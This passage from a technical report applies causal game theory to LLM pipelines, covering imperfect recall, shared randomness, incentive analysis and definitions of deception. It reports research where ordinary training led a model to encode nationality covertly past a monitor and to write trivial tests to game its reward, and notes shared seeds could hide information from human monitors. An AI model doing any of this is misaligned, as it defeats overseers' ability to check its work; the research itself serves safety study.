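The merged agent in the product-advice pipeline fails this test. At N it observes X, and at R it observes N but not X.

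Sufficient recall is weaker than perfect recall and requires only that an agent's own decision rules do not depend on one another in a circle. The merged agent forgets X but still has sufficient recall under the sales reward, because X does not affect sales. It lacks sufficient recall under the accuracy reward.

Fox and colleagues distinguish two kinds of imperfect recall. A forgetful agent can't recall an earlier observation or choice, but has a separate rule for each decision. An absent-minded agent can't tell whether it has already made a decision, so it has to use the same rule each time. The original diagram can look the same in both cases because it shows only that an arrow is missing. In the mechanized graph, an absent-minded agent has a single rule node with arrows to two or more decisions, and each arrow represents a separate random draw from that rule.

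| Pipeline, drawn as one agent | What the agent lacks at a later decision | Kind of memory |
|---|---|---|
| One model call after another, each with the full transcript | nothing | perfect recall |
| Searcher passes on a note that drops its finding | the search result | forgetful |
| Two calls with different prompts run in parallel | what the other call saw and chose | forgetful |
| Calls with the same weights and prompt, and no record of earlier calls | whether it has already acted | absent-minded |

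Absent-mindedness requires calls that the model can't tell apart, so shared weights alone don't cause it. The searcher and the writer could run on the same network, but their prompts would identify the job, so the network could follow one rule for notes and another for recommendations. A step number in the prompt is enough to remove absent-mindedness.

### Two identical calls

Suppose the orchestrator calls the searcher up to twice, with the same prompt each time. Each call either runs one search or stops the loop, and the searcher cannot tell from the prompt how many searches have already run. Stopping at the first call earns 0, because the pipeline has found nothing. Stopping at the second call earns 4, because one search was enough. Never stopping earns 1, because the penalty for the second search outweighs its benefit.

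The absent-minded driver, a puzzle by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, has these payoffs in the version that Fox and colleagues use. The driver should leave the highway at the second exit, but can't tell at either exit whether it is the first or the second.

An agent that remembered would search once, stop, and earn 4. The absent-minded agent has only one number to choose, the probability p of stopping at any call. Its expected payoff is

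$$EU(p)=0\cdot p+4\cdot(1-p)\,p+1\cdot(1-p)^2=1+2p-3p^2$$

Under a deterministic rule, the agent earns 1 if it always searches (p = 0) and 0 if it always stops (p = 1). The expected payoff is highest at p = 1/3, where its slope, 2 − 6p, is zero. The agent then stops at once with probability 1/3 and earns nothing. It searches once and stops with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, which contributes 8/9 to the expected payoff. It searches twice with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, which contributes 4/9. The total is 4/3.

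Randomizing only once does not help. If the agent draws a plan before the first call and follows it at both calls, the plan is either "always search" or "always stop", so the average payoff lies between 0 and 1. The same happens if the developer fixes the random seed so that the same prompt always produces the same output. Fixing the seed to make results reproducible would therefore leave this pipeline's average payoff at least a quarter below the best it can get without memory. Adding a step number to the prompt would triple that best payoff.

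*Imperfect-Recall Games* gives a longer version of the puzzle, in which the driver comes to three exits and earns 6 for taking the third and 0 otherwise. Every deterministic rule earns 0. Driving on with probability 2/3 at each exit earns 6 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 8/9 on average.

### Sampling at each call or following a plan

So far, this report has used behavioral policies, in which the agent makes a separate random draw at each decision. Under a mixed policy, the agent randomly draws one complete deterministic plan at the start and follows it. An agent can also combine the two by drawing a behavioral policy at the start and then sampling from it at each decision.

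Fox and colleagues use the mechanized graph to show the difference between behavioral and mixed policies. With a behavioral policy, nothing connects the random draws at different decisions. A mixed policy needs an extra decision node with no parents and with arrows into all of the agent's other decisions. The node's value is the plan, and its rule node holds the probabilities of the possible plans.

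In a pipeline, the extra node could be a random seed that every call receives, or an instruction that the orchestrator writes at the start of a request and copies into every prompt. In the lecture notes *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, Farina (2021) compares this to a team that writes its plans on slips of paper, seals them in envelopes and draws one before the game. If the team members can all see the same clock, they don't have to talk just before they play, because each can use the time to seed a random number generator and pick the same envelope.

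*Imperfect-Recall Games* leaves mixed policies out of its analysis because using them to coordinate one's actions would imply a form of memory. This objection is fair when a single system forgets, but weaker for a pipeline, where a random seed is easy to pass between calls. The modeler should still check that the calls receive the seed.

If the parts are separate players, an outside mediator can coordinate them, and the outcome can depend on when it gives its advice. In an example by Fox and colleagues, Alice is hard-working or lazy with equal probability. She sends Bob one of two signals, neither of which lowers her payoff, and he decides whether to hire her. Bob gets 10 for hiring a hard-working Alice, 0 for hiring a lazy one, and 6 for hiring nobody. Alice wants the job whether she is hard-working or lazy. If the mediator hands out complete plans at the start, Bob never hires her, so Alice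 gets 0 and Bob gets 6.

Suppose the mediator instead gives each piece of advice only when the decision comes up. It can then tell a hard-working Alice which signal Bob is looking for and leave a lazy Alice to guess. If Alice sends the right signal, she is now hard-working with probability 2/3, so hiring her is worth 20/3 to Bob on average. Alice's expected payoff rises to 3.5 and Bob's to 6.5. An orchestrator that releases instructions step by step can therefore support outcomes that it couldn't by sending them all at the start, provided it can tell what situation each call is in.

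### Two calls against an adversary

A shared seed lowers the payoff of the search loop, but it can raise the payoff of other pipelines. Suppose a seller plants fake reviews on one of two sites, A or B. The pipeline runs two calls in parallel, and each call chooses one site. One call reads the reviews there, and the other checks the reviewers' accounts. If both calls choose the site with the fakes, they expose them, and the pipeline earns 1 while the seller loses 1. Otherwise the pipeline and the seller both get 0. The seller knows the pipeline's policy but not its random draws. Farina analyzes the same game with three players who each turn a penny to heads or tails.

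Let x and y be the probabilities that the two calls choose A. If they sample independently, they expose fakes on A with probability xy and fakes on B with probability (1 − x)(1 − y). The seller picks the site with the lower probability, so the most that the pipeline can guarantee itself is

$$\max_{x,y}\;\min\{\,xy,\;(1-x)(1-y)\,\}=\tfrac14$$

To see why, suppose x + y is at most 1. Then y is at most 1 − x, so xy is at most x(1 − x), which is at most 1/4. If x + y is greater than 1, the same argument applies to site B. The calls reach 1/4 when each chooses A with probability 1/2.

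With a shared random seed, both calls go to A or both go to B, with equal probability, and they expose the fakes half the time whatever the seller does. No policy can guarantee more, because the seller can also choose at random. A modeler who represents the two calls as one fully coordinated agent therefore predicts twice the detection rate that independent calls can guarantee.

Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, studied teams of this kind, whose members share a payoff and face a single adversary. They proved that if the members sample independently and maximize the payoff the team can guarantee, their policies always form a Nash equilibrium with some response by the adversary, as Schulman and Vazirani (2019) recount in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*. Von Stengel and Koller also gave an example of a two-member team that does worse than it would with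 shared randomness. Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, extended the existence result to games with infinitely many strategies, under some conditions on the payoffs.

Schulman and Vazirani calculated how large the loss from lacking shared randomness can be. If the pipeline needs k calls to choose the same site, independent calls can guarantee only 1/2ᵏ, while calls with a shared seed can guarantee 1/2. For ten calls, the guarantees are about 0.001 and 0.5. Their bound implies that the loss can't be larger in any game with two options per call, payoffs between 0 and 1, and a value of 1/2 under a shared seed.

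A shared seed can also serve as a secret key. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one team member learns a random bit and sends a one-bit public message. A teammate and an opponent then both guess the original bit, and the team wins if only the teammate is right. Without shared randomness, the team can guarantee winning only a quarter of the time. If the two teammates share a coin flip, the sender can report the true bit on heads and its opposite on tails. The teammate decodes the message, the opponent learns nothing from it, and the team wins half the time. The parts of a pipeline could in principle use a seed in the same way to hide information in notes that a human monitor reads.

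### When does an equilibrium exist?

With three separate players, the fake-review game has an equilibrium in which all three choose between the sites with equal probability. It has none if the modeler merges the two calls into one agent that samples independently at each call. When the seller chooses evenly, the merged agent can change both decision rules at once and send both calls to A, which raises its payoff from 1/4 to 1/2. The seller will then use B. If the seller favors one site, the merged agent sends both calls there, and the seller again has a reason to switch sites.

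Fox and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that either forgetfulness or absent-mindedness can leave a game with no equilibrium in behavioral policies. The standard existence proof requires the average of two best responses to also be a best response. This fails when the seller chooses evenly. Sending both calls to A is then a best response, and so is sending both to B, but averaging the two rules separately at each call sends the calls to different sites half the time, which is worse than following either rule.

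When everyone else's policy is fixed, an agent that isn't absent-minded gains nothing by randomizing, because some deterministic policy always does at least as well (Proposition 2). The agent's expected payoff is linear in the probabilities at any one decision, so the agent can move all the probability there to the best action and then do the same at the next decision. This argument fails for an absent-minded agent because changing its rule changes several decisions at once. That is why the payoff in the search loop contains p² and peaks at a value of p between 0 and 1.

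Proposition 3 states when equilibria are certain to exist:

- If every agent has sufficient recall, there is an equilibrium in behavioral policies.
- If the graph has no cycle among any of the decision rules, including those of different agents, there is an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes.
- If agents may draw complete plans at the start, there is always an equilibrium.

An agent with one decision automatically has sufficient recall. A diagram that treats every call as a separate player with one decision therefore always has an equilibrium, but merging players can leave it with none. The check for cycles is fast even for large diagrams, but it assumes that each rule governs only one decision, so it does not cover identical calls that share a rule.

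The merged agent in the product-advice pipeline lacks sufficient recall under the accuracy reward, but it still has a best policy because the pipeline's score no longer depends on any other agent's choices. However, the modeler can no longer find that policy by optimizing one decision rule and then the other, because neither can be settled first. If there is also an adversary, the modeler should either keep the parts separate or, if the pipeline has a plan, add a node for it.

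### Passing information through actions

A missing memory edge does not mean that the information is lost, because an earlier part can encode it in something that a later part sees. The best-known example is Witsenhausen's two-step problem from 1968. Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, give its standard version with numbers:

1. A quantity starts at a random value with mean 0 and standard deviation 5.
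2. A first controller sees the value exactly and can change it, at a cost of 0.04 times the square of the change.
3. A second controller sees the new value with random noise of standard deviation 1 and can change it for free.
4. The pair also pays the square of whatever value remains at the end.

If the second controller remembered what the first one saw, the cost would be zero, because the first would do nothing and the second would cancel the value exactly. Without that memory, the average cost is 0.9615 if the first controller does nothing. If each controller has to make a change proportional to what it observes, the lowest average cost is 0.96.

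A different policy has an average cost below 0.3742. The first controller moves every positive value to 4 and every negative value to −4. The second then only has to distinguish 4 from −4, and noise of this size rarely causes a mistake. The first step has an average cost below 0.3634, and mistakes add less than 0.0108. The first controller's action therefore both changes the quantity and signals its new value to the second controller.

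*General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) explains that dynamic programming, the usual method for such problems, which works backward from the last step, does not apply here because the second controller does not see the first one's observation. According to Zhu and Başar, nobody has found a formula for the best policy.

The product-advice pipeline can develop a similar code. With the accuracy reward and a small bonus for short notes, the searcher does best to report only failures. A note with no finding then means that the searcher found no failure, so a modeler who treats the note as empty will wrongly conclude that the writer is guessing.

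Longer chains can make the division of labor unstable. Zhu and Başar added a third controller and looked for the best linear rules. They found three solutions that small adjustments could not improve. The first two controllers share the work in the solution with the lowest loss, about 0.90. In another, the first controller does nearly everything, and in the third, neither of the first two does much. Both of these have a loss of about 0.96. Sharing has the lowest loss of the three only if the variance of the starting value is between about 21.9 and 28.2. Outside that range, the best solution found jumps to one of the other two.

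These numbers don't apply to language models, which read notes without random noise and can exchange whole paragraphs. Codes become more useful when notes are costly or the developer restricts their content.

### How hard are these games to solve?

Forgetting also makes optimization harder. Fox and colleagues study the problem of deciding whether an agent can get more than a given amount of utility while everyone else's policy is fixed. This problem is NP-complete even for diagrams that are nearly trees, where probabilities are easy to compute. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are easy to check, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding them. Fox and colleagues' problem becomes manageable if probabilities are easy to compute and the agent has only a few decisions, each with few inputs.

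Without sufficient recall, no polynomial-time algorithm can even decide, for every diagram, whether an equilibrium in behavioral policies exists. This holds even if the diagram has no chance nodes.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* compares two goals for a single agent, possibly absent-minded, with no opponents. The first is to find the best joint policy. Deciding whether any policy reaches a given payoff is NP-complete at high precision. The second is to find a policy that is approximately optimal at each decision when the rest of the policy is held fixed. This can be done in polynomial time if precision is moderate and each decision has a limited number of actions. So finding a policy that no part can improve alone can be much easier than finding the best joint policy.

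For two opposing teams, Carminati and colleagues show that finding the best guaranteed payoff is probably harder than any NP-complete problem, and probably harder still if teammates can't share randomness. They also give a method, which works well when teammates have similar information, that replaces the team with a coordinator who knows only what no member will ever forget. The coordinator can't see a member's private observations, so it issues a prescription that specifies an action for each possible observation. In the product-advice pipeline, a prescription could be "if the product works, omit the finding, and if it fails, report it". The coordinator never forgets, so standard methods for games with perfect recall apply.

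The size of the resulting problem is at most proportional to

$$|\mathcal{H}|\,(b+1)^{k+1}$$

where |H| is the number of positions in the original game, b is the largest number of actions at any decision, and k measures how much the information of teammates can differ. With two actions, the second factor is 9 for k = 1, when all teammates know the same things, and 177,147 for k = 10. In the experiments of Carminati and colleagues, the method was much faster than earlier ones on games with a low k.

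For a pipeline of language models, b is the number of texts a call could write, so a modeler has to group the texts into a few categories before using the method. The method also requires every player to know how many moves have been made, which rules out absent-mindedness. The two sides must have exactly opposite payoffs, and teammates must have the same payoff. *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players* (2025) points out that the standard solution concepts for teams do not work when members have different utilities, so those concepts do not apply to a pipeline scored like SPLIT.

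### Which memory edges should the modeler draw?

A modeler should draw an arrow from an earlier observation or choice to a later decision only if the pipeline carries that information, for example in a transcript, a shared file or a step counter. Adding the missing arrows would describe a more capable system than the one the developer has built, even though an agent with perfect recall is easier to solve and always has an equilibrium in behavioral policies.

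With the accuracy reward and the 0.1 bonus for short notes, an agent that still saw X when choosing its recommendation could score 1.1 by always writing the short note and answering correctly. Without the arrow from X to R, the best possible score is 1.06. In the fake-review game, an arrow from the first call's choice to the second call's decision would let the second call follow the first. The model would then predict a detection rate of 1/2 even if the calls share no seed or messages.

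Sometimes the extra arrow leaves the predicted sales unchanged. Under the sales reward, for example, the merged agent sells to every user whether or not it remembers X. But the arrow can still change whether the diagram shows the pipeline deceiving the user, because deception depends on what the agent knows when it answers.

Leaving out arrows that exist is also a mistake. If the orchestrator copies the raw search results into the writer's prompt, a diagram without the arrow from X to R will predict codes and wrong answers that the pipeline has no incentive to produce. The arrows may also differ between requests. If the orchestrator cuts off long transcripts, the writer gets the whole transcript in a short session but only the latest part in a long one, so the modeler needs a separate diagram for each case.

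## When do the merged and separate models disagree about incentives?

Two diagrams of the same pipeline can predict the same sales but differ on what the pipeline has an incentive to influence. This difference matters to a developer because a pipeline can sell well without having an incentive to influence its users' beliefs. The standard definition of such an incentive covers only diagrams with one agent and one decision, so the result of applying it to a pipeline depends on how the modeler has drawn the parts.

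### What counts as an incentive to influence something

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive with a thought experiment. An agent takes its best action. Now suppose that one variable, Z, takes the value it would have had under some other action d, while all the other effects of the agent's action stay as they were. If this changes the agent's expected utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on Z. In symbols,

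$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U_{Z_d}\mid \mathbf{pa}_D\big]\;\neq\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U\mid \mathbf{pa}_D\big]$$

Here **pa** is what the agent observes at its decision D, and the term on the left is the utility in the altered case. The inequality must hold for every optimal policy π*.

Suppose users buy exactly what the product-advice pipeline recommends, and a merged agent earns 1 per sale. The agent recommends the product and earns 1. If the user instead did what they would have done after a warning, the agent would earn 0, so it has an incentive to influence the purchase. A recommendation may also change how long the user spends reading, but the agent has no incentive to influence reading time because it doesn't affect the payoff. The definition excludes such side effects, as well as anything the agent can't affect. For example, richer users might buy more, but no answer changes the user's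 budget.

A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on Z if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through Z to the agent's utility. Here "allows" means that some probabilities and payoffs would produce the incentive, so the actual ones may not produce it even when the path exists.

A related concept is value of information. A variable has value of information for an agent if observing it raises the highest utility the agent can attain. The search result has none for an agent paid per sale. When the pipeline recommends everything, the search result's value of information for the user is 0.4, because seeing the result would raise the user's average utility from 0.2 to 0.6.

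Both definitions assume a single decision. To apply them to one decision in a larger diagram, a modeler can fix the rules of all the other decisions, which turns those decisions into chance nodes. This is harmless if the other rules really are fixed, but it can give badly wrong results if they adapt.

### An incentive that appears only after merging

The actor-critic system is the clearest case in which a whole system seems to have an incentive that its parts seem to lack. Suppose the actor chooses between action 0, which leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1, which leads there with probability 0.9. The reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 otherwise. The actor's utility is again the critic's prediction for the action taken. The critic's utility is its accuracy, measured here as the negative of the squared difference between that prediction and the actual reward.

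An accurate critic predicts 0.2 for action 0 and 0.9 for action 1. The actor therefore takes action 1, and the expected reward is 0.9. One can draw this system in three ways:

| Diagram | Paths from a decision to its owner's utility | Incentive on the state, by the path test |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and critic as two players | action → prediction for that action; critic's predictions → prediction for that action → accuracy | none |
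| Critic as the only agent | critic's predictions → prediction for that action → accuracy | none |
| One merged agent | action → state → reward | yes |

Calculating the utilities gives the same result as checking the paths. In the merged diagram, the agent's average utility is 0.9. If the state were what it would have been under action 0, the agent's utility would be 0.2, so it has an incentive to influence the state. In the two-player diagram, the actor's utility is the critic's prediction for action 1, which is 0.9 whatever the state turns out to be, so the actor has no such incentive. Neither does the critic, because its predictions don't affect the state once the actor's rule is fixed. The two-player diagram does contain a path from the actor's decision through the state and the reward to the critic's utility, but the test counts only paths whose decision and utility belong to the same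 player.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised this case privately in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis with diagrams. In any practical sense, the system is trying to influence the state or the reward, but drawing the critic as the only agent, which looks reasonable, leads to the opposite conclusion.

Kenton and colleagues reply that the diagram is wrong because the actor is also an agent by their adaptation test. The correct diagram then has two players, so the single-agent test doesn't apply to it. They add that the merged diagram is also accurate, though less detailed, and that it has the expected incentives on the state and the reward.

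This answers only half of the objection. A modeler who correctly draws the system with two players avoids the false conclusion but still can't reach a conclusion from that diagram. Any conclusion has to come from the merged diagram, and Kenton and colleagues gave no argument that it was valid.

Jørgensen and colleagues supplied one in 2026. Let s₀ and s₁ be the probabilities that actions 0 and 1 lead to state 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of a reward in states 0 and 1. Their Proposition 17 rests on the fact that both models choose action 1 exactly when

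$$(1-s_0)\,r_0+s_0\,r_1\;\le\;(1-s_1)\,r_0+s_1\,r_1$$

The two sides are the critic's predictions in the two-player model and the merged agent's expected rewards in the merged model, so the models agree after any change to these four probabilities. For example, if the reward moves to state 0, the critic predicts 0.8 and 0.1, and the chosen action switches to 0 in both models. The merged model therefore meets the consistency condition for a valid abstraction, and its agent plays a best response with the reward as its utility.

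The merged model leaves the critic out, so it can't represent a change to the critic alone, such as someone reprogramming it to overrate action 0. The proof also uses a critic that predicts correctly for both actions, which the critic's payoff doesn't guarantee. Suppose the actor always takes action 0. The critic can then predict 0.1 for action 1 without lowering its payoff, because that prediction is never tested. Given that prediction, the actor prefers action 0, which yields 0.2. Both are playing best responses, and the expected reward stays at 0.2. So the merged model describes a system whose critic has learned about both actions, which in training requires the actor to try them.

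### An incentive that merging wrongly adds

Merging can also produce an incentive that training never created. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method whose name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on all the rewards that follow it. MONA trains each action only on the reward for that step, which includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later:

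$$\text{ordinary: maximize } \mathbb{E}\sum_{j\ge i}\gamma^{\,j-i}r_j\qquad\qquad\text{MONA: maximize } r_i^{I}+r_i^{A}$$

In these formulas, i is the current step, γ discounts later rewards, the superscript I marks the immediate reward, and the superscript A marks the approval. The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacks, in which an early action sets up a later one to score well without doing what the developer wanted.

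Their Theorem 3.1 applies the path test to both methods. When an ordinary agent takes action aᵢ, it has a control incentive on every state and every reward from step i to the end, because a path runs from the action through each later state to a later reward. A MONA agent has a control incentive only on the immediate reward, the approval and the state that the action leads to. Later rewards aren't utilities for this decision, so the paths to them don't count.

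One of the experiments has nearly the same structure as the product-advice pipeline. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, summarizes a loan application, then accepts or rejects the loan after seeing only the summary. A monitor, which is a frozen copy of the same model, penalizes any mention of the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the correct decision is "accept" for every Welsh applicant and "reject" for every English one. The applicant's cash flow predicts the correct decision only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

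They trained the model five times with each method, using the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether the reward for the decision also trained the summary.

With ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4. It had learned to describe English applicants in a more negative or questioning tone and to read that tone at the second step. The monitor barely penalized this, with average penalties below 0.002 on a scale up to 1. To confirm the cause, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the stated nationality in each application. The ordinary model's score fell sharply. MONA's score, which was about the best possible without using nationality, barely changed.

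Suppose a modeler merges the two steps into one agent and adds their rewards into one utility. The merged agent has an incentive to put nationality into the summary, because perfect decisions earn 1.0 and fair ones 0.4. This describes ordinary training well but is wrong for MONA. Which model is right depends on which reward trains which decision. The list of rewards doesn't show this, and neither does the number of networks, because a single network performs both steps under both methods.

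A second experiment shows that the absence of an incentive guarantees little. The model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then code to solve it. The code earned a reward based on the share of those tests it passed. Another model graded the tests for validity and correctness but not coverage. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a list that was already sorted and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent submitted code that sorted the list, and its solutions did better on held-out tests.

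The grade for the tests had a weight of 0.1. Suppose that careful and trivial tests both earn full marks, and that the code passes 70% of the careful tests and all of the trivial ones. The summed reward is then 0.8 for careful tests and 1.1 for trivial ones, so a merged agent writes trivial tests. Under MONA, both kinds earn 0.1 at the first step, so the test writer has no reason to prefer either, and its choice depends on its earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks but does not guarantee that none occur. MONA also does not prevent hacks that need only one step, such as misleading the overseer who gives the approval.

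The result depends on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make a decision from each summary and used the outcome as the approval. The summaries soon encoded nationality again. The summary affects the approval through the frozen model's decision, and this path still matters for incentives even though a frozen model isn't an agent. A developer recreates this path by training the searcher on what a frozen writer does with the searcher's notes.

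### Parts that look fixed but adapt

So far, every error came from how the modeler assigned decisions and payoffs. Even when those assignments are correct, the modeler can miss an incentive in a part of the diagram drawn as fixed.

Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the path test allows an incentive to influence opinions. The system might show posts that stir up strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user. The path then runs from the posts to the predicted clicks without passing through the user's opinions. Farquhar and colleagues regard this design as a special case of MONA in which only the approval remains.

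Everitt and colleagues add the condition that the model must predict whether the original user, not yet affected by earlier posts, would click. They suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw only that post.

Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly fit such models to past user data instead, and that the diagram looks the same either way. Suppose new users click a calm post with probability 0.3 and an angry one with probability 0.2, but users who have seen many angry posts click the next one with probability 0.5. A model fitted to new users predicts more clicks on the calm post, but one fitted to the logs of users who have seen many angry posts predicts more clicks on the angry post, so the recommender shows the angry post.

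If angry posts no longer affected users' opinions, the model's prediction for those posts would fall to 0.2 once someone refitted it to the new logs, and the recommender would go back to calm posts. The recommender's rule therefore depends on how its posts change people, which is why this is influence and not an accident. The original diagram doesn't show this dependence, but the mechanized graph does, as a path from the node behind the user's new opinion, through the node behind the predicted clicks, to the recommender's rule.

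Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only when every variable with an arrow into its added node is a decision. In other words, everything the modeler has drawn as a fact of the environment must stay the same when other parts change. They note that the example casts doubt on published uses of the method, though the condition is often a reasonable assumption.

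This assumption is worth checking in a pipeline. A reward model that the developer refits to customer data each month violates it, and so does a search index that ranks pages by clicks. Both can carry an incentive from one part of the pipeline to another without being agents with their own goals.

### What exists for several players

Game theorists have tools for diagrams with several players, though they built them for another purpose. Pfeffer and Gal showed in 2007 that if an agent in a MAID has any reason to prefer one action to another, its decision fits at least one of four reasoning patterns. This assumes that agents don't base their choices on irrelevant information. Antos and Pfeffer (2012), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, describe the patterns as follows:

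- **Direct effect**: the agent can affect its own payoff without going through another agent's decision.
- **Manipulation**: the agent can affect another agent's payoff, and so get that agent to do what it wants.
- **Signaling**: the agent knows something that matters to another agent, and its action conveys this information.
- **Revealing-denying**: the agent controls whether another agent receives some information.

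"Manipulation" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. A writer that talks a user into a purchase isn't manipulating the user in this sense, because the recommendation affects the user's payoff only through the user's own choice to buy. The writer would be manipulating the user if it could also offer a discount.

Antos and Pfeffer use the patterns to simplify games. Their algorithm replaces any decision that fits no pattern with a random choice, removes arrows that bring an agent useless information, and repeats this until nothing changes. It runs in polynomial time, and every equilibrium of the simplified game is also an equilibrium of the original one if the removed decisions stay random. Under JOINT, with both parts paid per purchase, it removes both of the pipeline's decisions:

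1. The searcher's note can raise its payoff only through the writer, and nothing the searcher knows matters to a writer that is paid per sale. The note fits no pattern, so it becomes random.
2. The recommendation now carries no information about the product, and it can't affect the user's payoff in any other way. It fits no pattern either and becomes random.
3. Only the user's decision is left, and a user with no information about the product buys it.

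This matches the earlier result that the user always buys and earns 0.2 in every equilibrium. Under SPLIT, the searcher's decision remains because the length of the note directly affects the searcher's payoff. The writer's decision still drops out, and sales are the same.

The patterns don't solve the actor-critic puzzle. They classify the actor's and the critic's decisions as each having a direct effect on that agent's own payoff, but they don't identify which variables a group of agents has an incentive to influence. Hammond and colleagues show that causal games cover earlier models of control incentives as well as manipulation and signaling, so all of these concepts can at least be expressed in one framework. Kenton and colleagues call for a further incentive concept for several agents, one that captures the joint influence of the actor and the critic on the state and the reward.

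They propose adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence. The test can serve as a stopgap here, since it works on a group of parts as well as on one. The modeler changes how a variable responds to the system's actions, lets every part adapt, and checks whether the actions change. If the two actions in the actor-critic example swap their probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, the critic revises its predictions and the actor switches to action 0. Together, the two parts respond to how actions lead to states, even though neither values the state.

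The modeler must also check that some part of the pipeline can affect the variable. A writer rewarded for correct answers adapts to the search tool's reliability only because the tool is a source of information, and the writer can't change what the tool finds.

### Who has an incentive to influence the user's belief?

To ask this question about the product-advice pipeline, the modeler adds a chance node K between the recommendation R and the purchase B. K is the user's estimate of the probability that the product works. Suppose for now that users trust the pipeline and buy exactly when it recommends the product.

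| Scoring | From the note N to its owner's payoff | From R to its owner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Merged agent, paid per sale | N → R → K → B → payoff | R → K → B → payoff |
| JOINT | N → R → K → B → payoff | R → K → B → payoff |
| SPLIT | N → payoff | R → K → B → payoff |

The writer has the same incentive in all three rows. It earns 1 after a recommendation, and would earn 0 if the user instead held the belief a warning would have produced.

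The searcher's incentive under JOINT depends on how the writer uses the searcher's notes. If the writer recommends every product, the note has no effect, so the searcher lacks the incentive even though the path exists. If the writer recommends a product only when the note reads "works", the searcher has the incentive whenever the product works, because it would lose a sale by leaving out the finding.

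Under SPLIT, the searcher has no incentive to influence the user's belief, whatever the writer does. The searcher's short notes may still leave the user badly informed as a side effect, like the reading time in the earlier example. A developer who looks only for incentives will miss this.

Adding up the payoffs under SPLIT would hide this difference. Suppose the writer is a frozen model that recommends a product only when the note reads "works", and that a sale earns the pipeline 2. A merged agent with the summed payoff earns 2 by reporting that a product works and 1 by writing a short note, so it reports every working product and sells to 60% of users. The separate searcher writes short notes, so the actual pipeline sells nothing. Adding the payoffs also requires deciding how much a sale is worth relative to a short note. If a sale earned 1 instead of 2, the merged agent would be indifferent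 between reporting a working product and writing a short note, while the separate searcher would behave as before.

These incentives also depend on how users respond to the answer. In one equilibrium of the game, the pipeline always recommends and users buy only on a recommendation, so the writer has an incentive to influence the user's belief because a warning would lose the sale. In another, users buy regardless of the answer, and the writer has no such incentive. Sales are 1.0 in both, so the developer can't tell them apart from sales figures alone and would have to show some users a warning to see whether they still buy.

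A developer who finds the incentive may try to remove it by rewarding the writer for something other than sales. Suppose the writer's reward is now the score that a third model call, the reviewer, gives its answer, and the reviewer is rewarded for predicting purchases accurately. The writer's path runs from R to the score, and the reviewer's runs from the score to its accuracy. Neither path passes through the user's belief, so the path test finds no incentive for either the writer or the reviewer to influence that belief.

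This is the actor-critic system again. If trusting users buy after every recommendation and never after a warning, the reviewer learns to score recommendations at 1 and warnings at 0, and the writer recommends everything. If users start buying only what the pipeline warns them against, the reviewer's scores reverse after retraining and the writer switches to warnings. Together, the writer and reviewer still respond to how answers affect what users believe and buy. To remove this dependence, the developer would have to stop fitting the reviewer to purchases, for instance by training it to score whether the answer matches the search result. A merged agent with that payoff has no path through the user's belief either.

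## Can a pipeline deceive its user when none of its parts does?

A pipeline with an incentive to influence its users' beliefs might do so truthfully, without deceiving them. Deception also depends on what the pipeline is trying to bring about and what it believes. In a pipeline, the aim and the belief can belong to different model calls. For example, the only call that has the search result may not be the one with a stake in the sale.

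### Deception, belief and intention in causal games

The usual definition for causal games comes from Ward, Toni and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it in three clauses. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
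3. S does not believe φ.

Both "believes" and "intentionally" are defined by behavior, so applying them doesn't require looking inside the agent. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would act differently if it observed that φ is false. An agent whose behavior doesn't respond to φ doesn't count as believing φ. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) point out in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that an observer can't identify such an agent's belief about φ.

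The definition doesn't require a false statement, so leaving something out can be enough. When Starace and colleagues evaluated a game character built to deceive players, 95.8% of its deception was misdirection rather than fabrication.

For intention, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, ask what would happen if the outcome were guaranteed. An agent intends to cause an outcome if some alternative would have been just as good for the agent, had the alternative been certain to bring about the same outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still set the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy it. In symbols, an agent following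 policy π intends the outcome of Y if, for some alternative policy π̂,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_{\pi}\mid W}\big]$$

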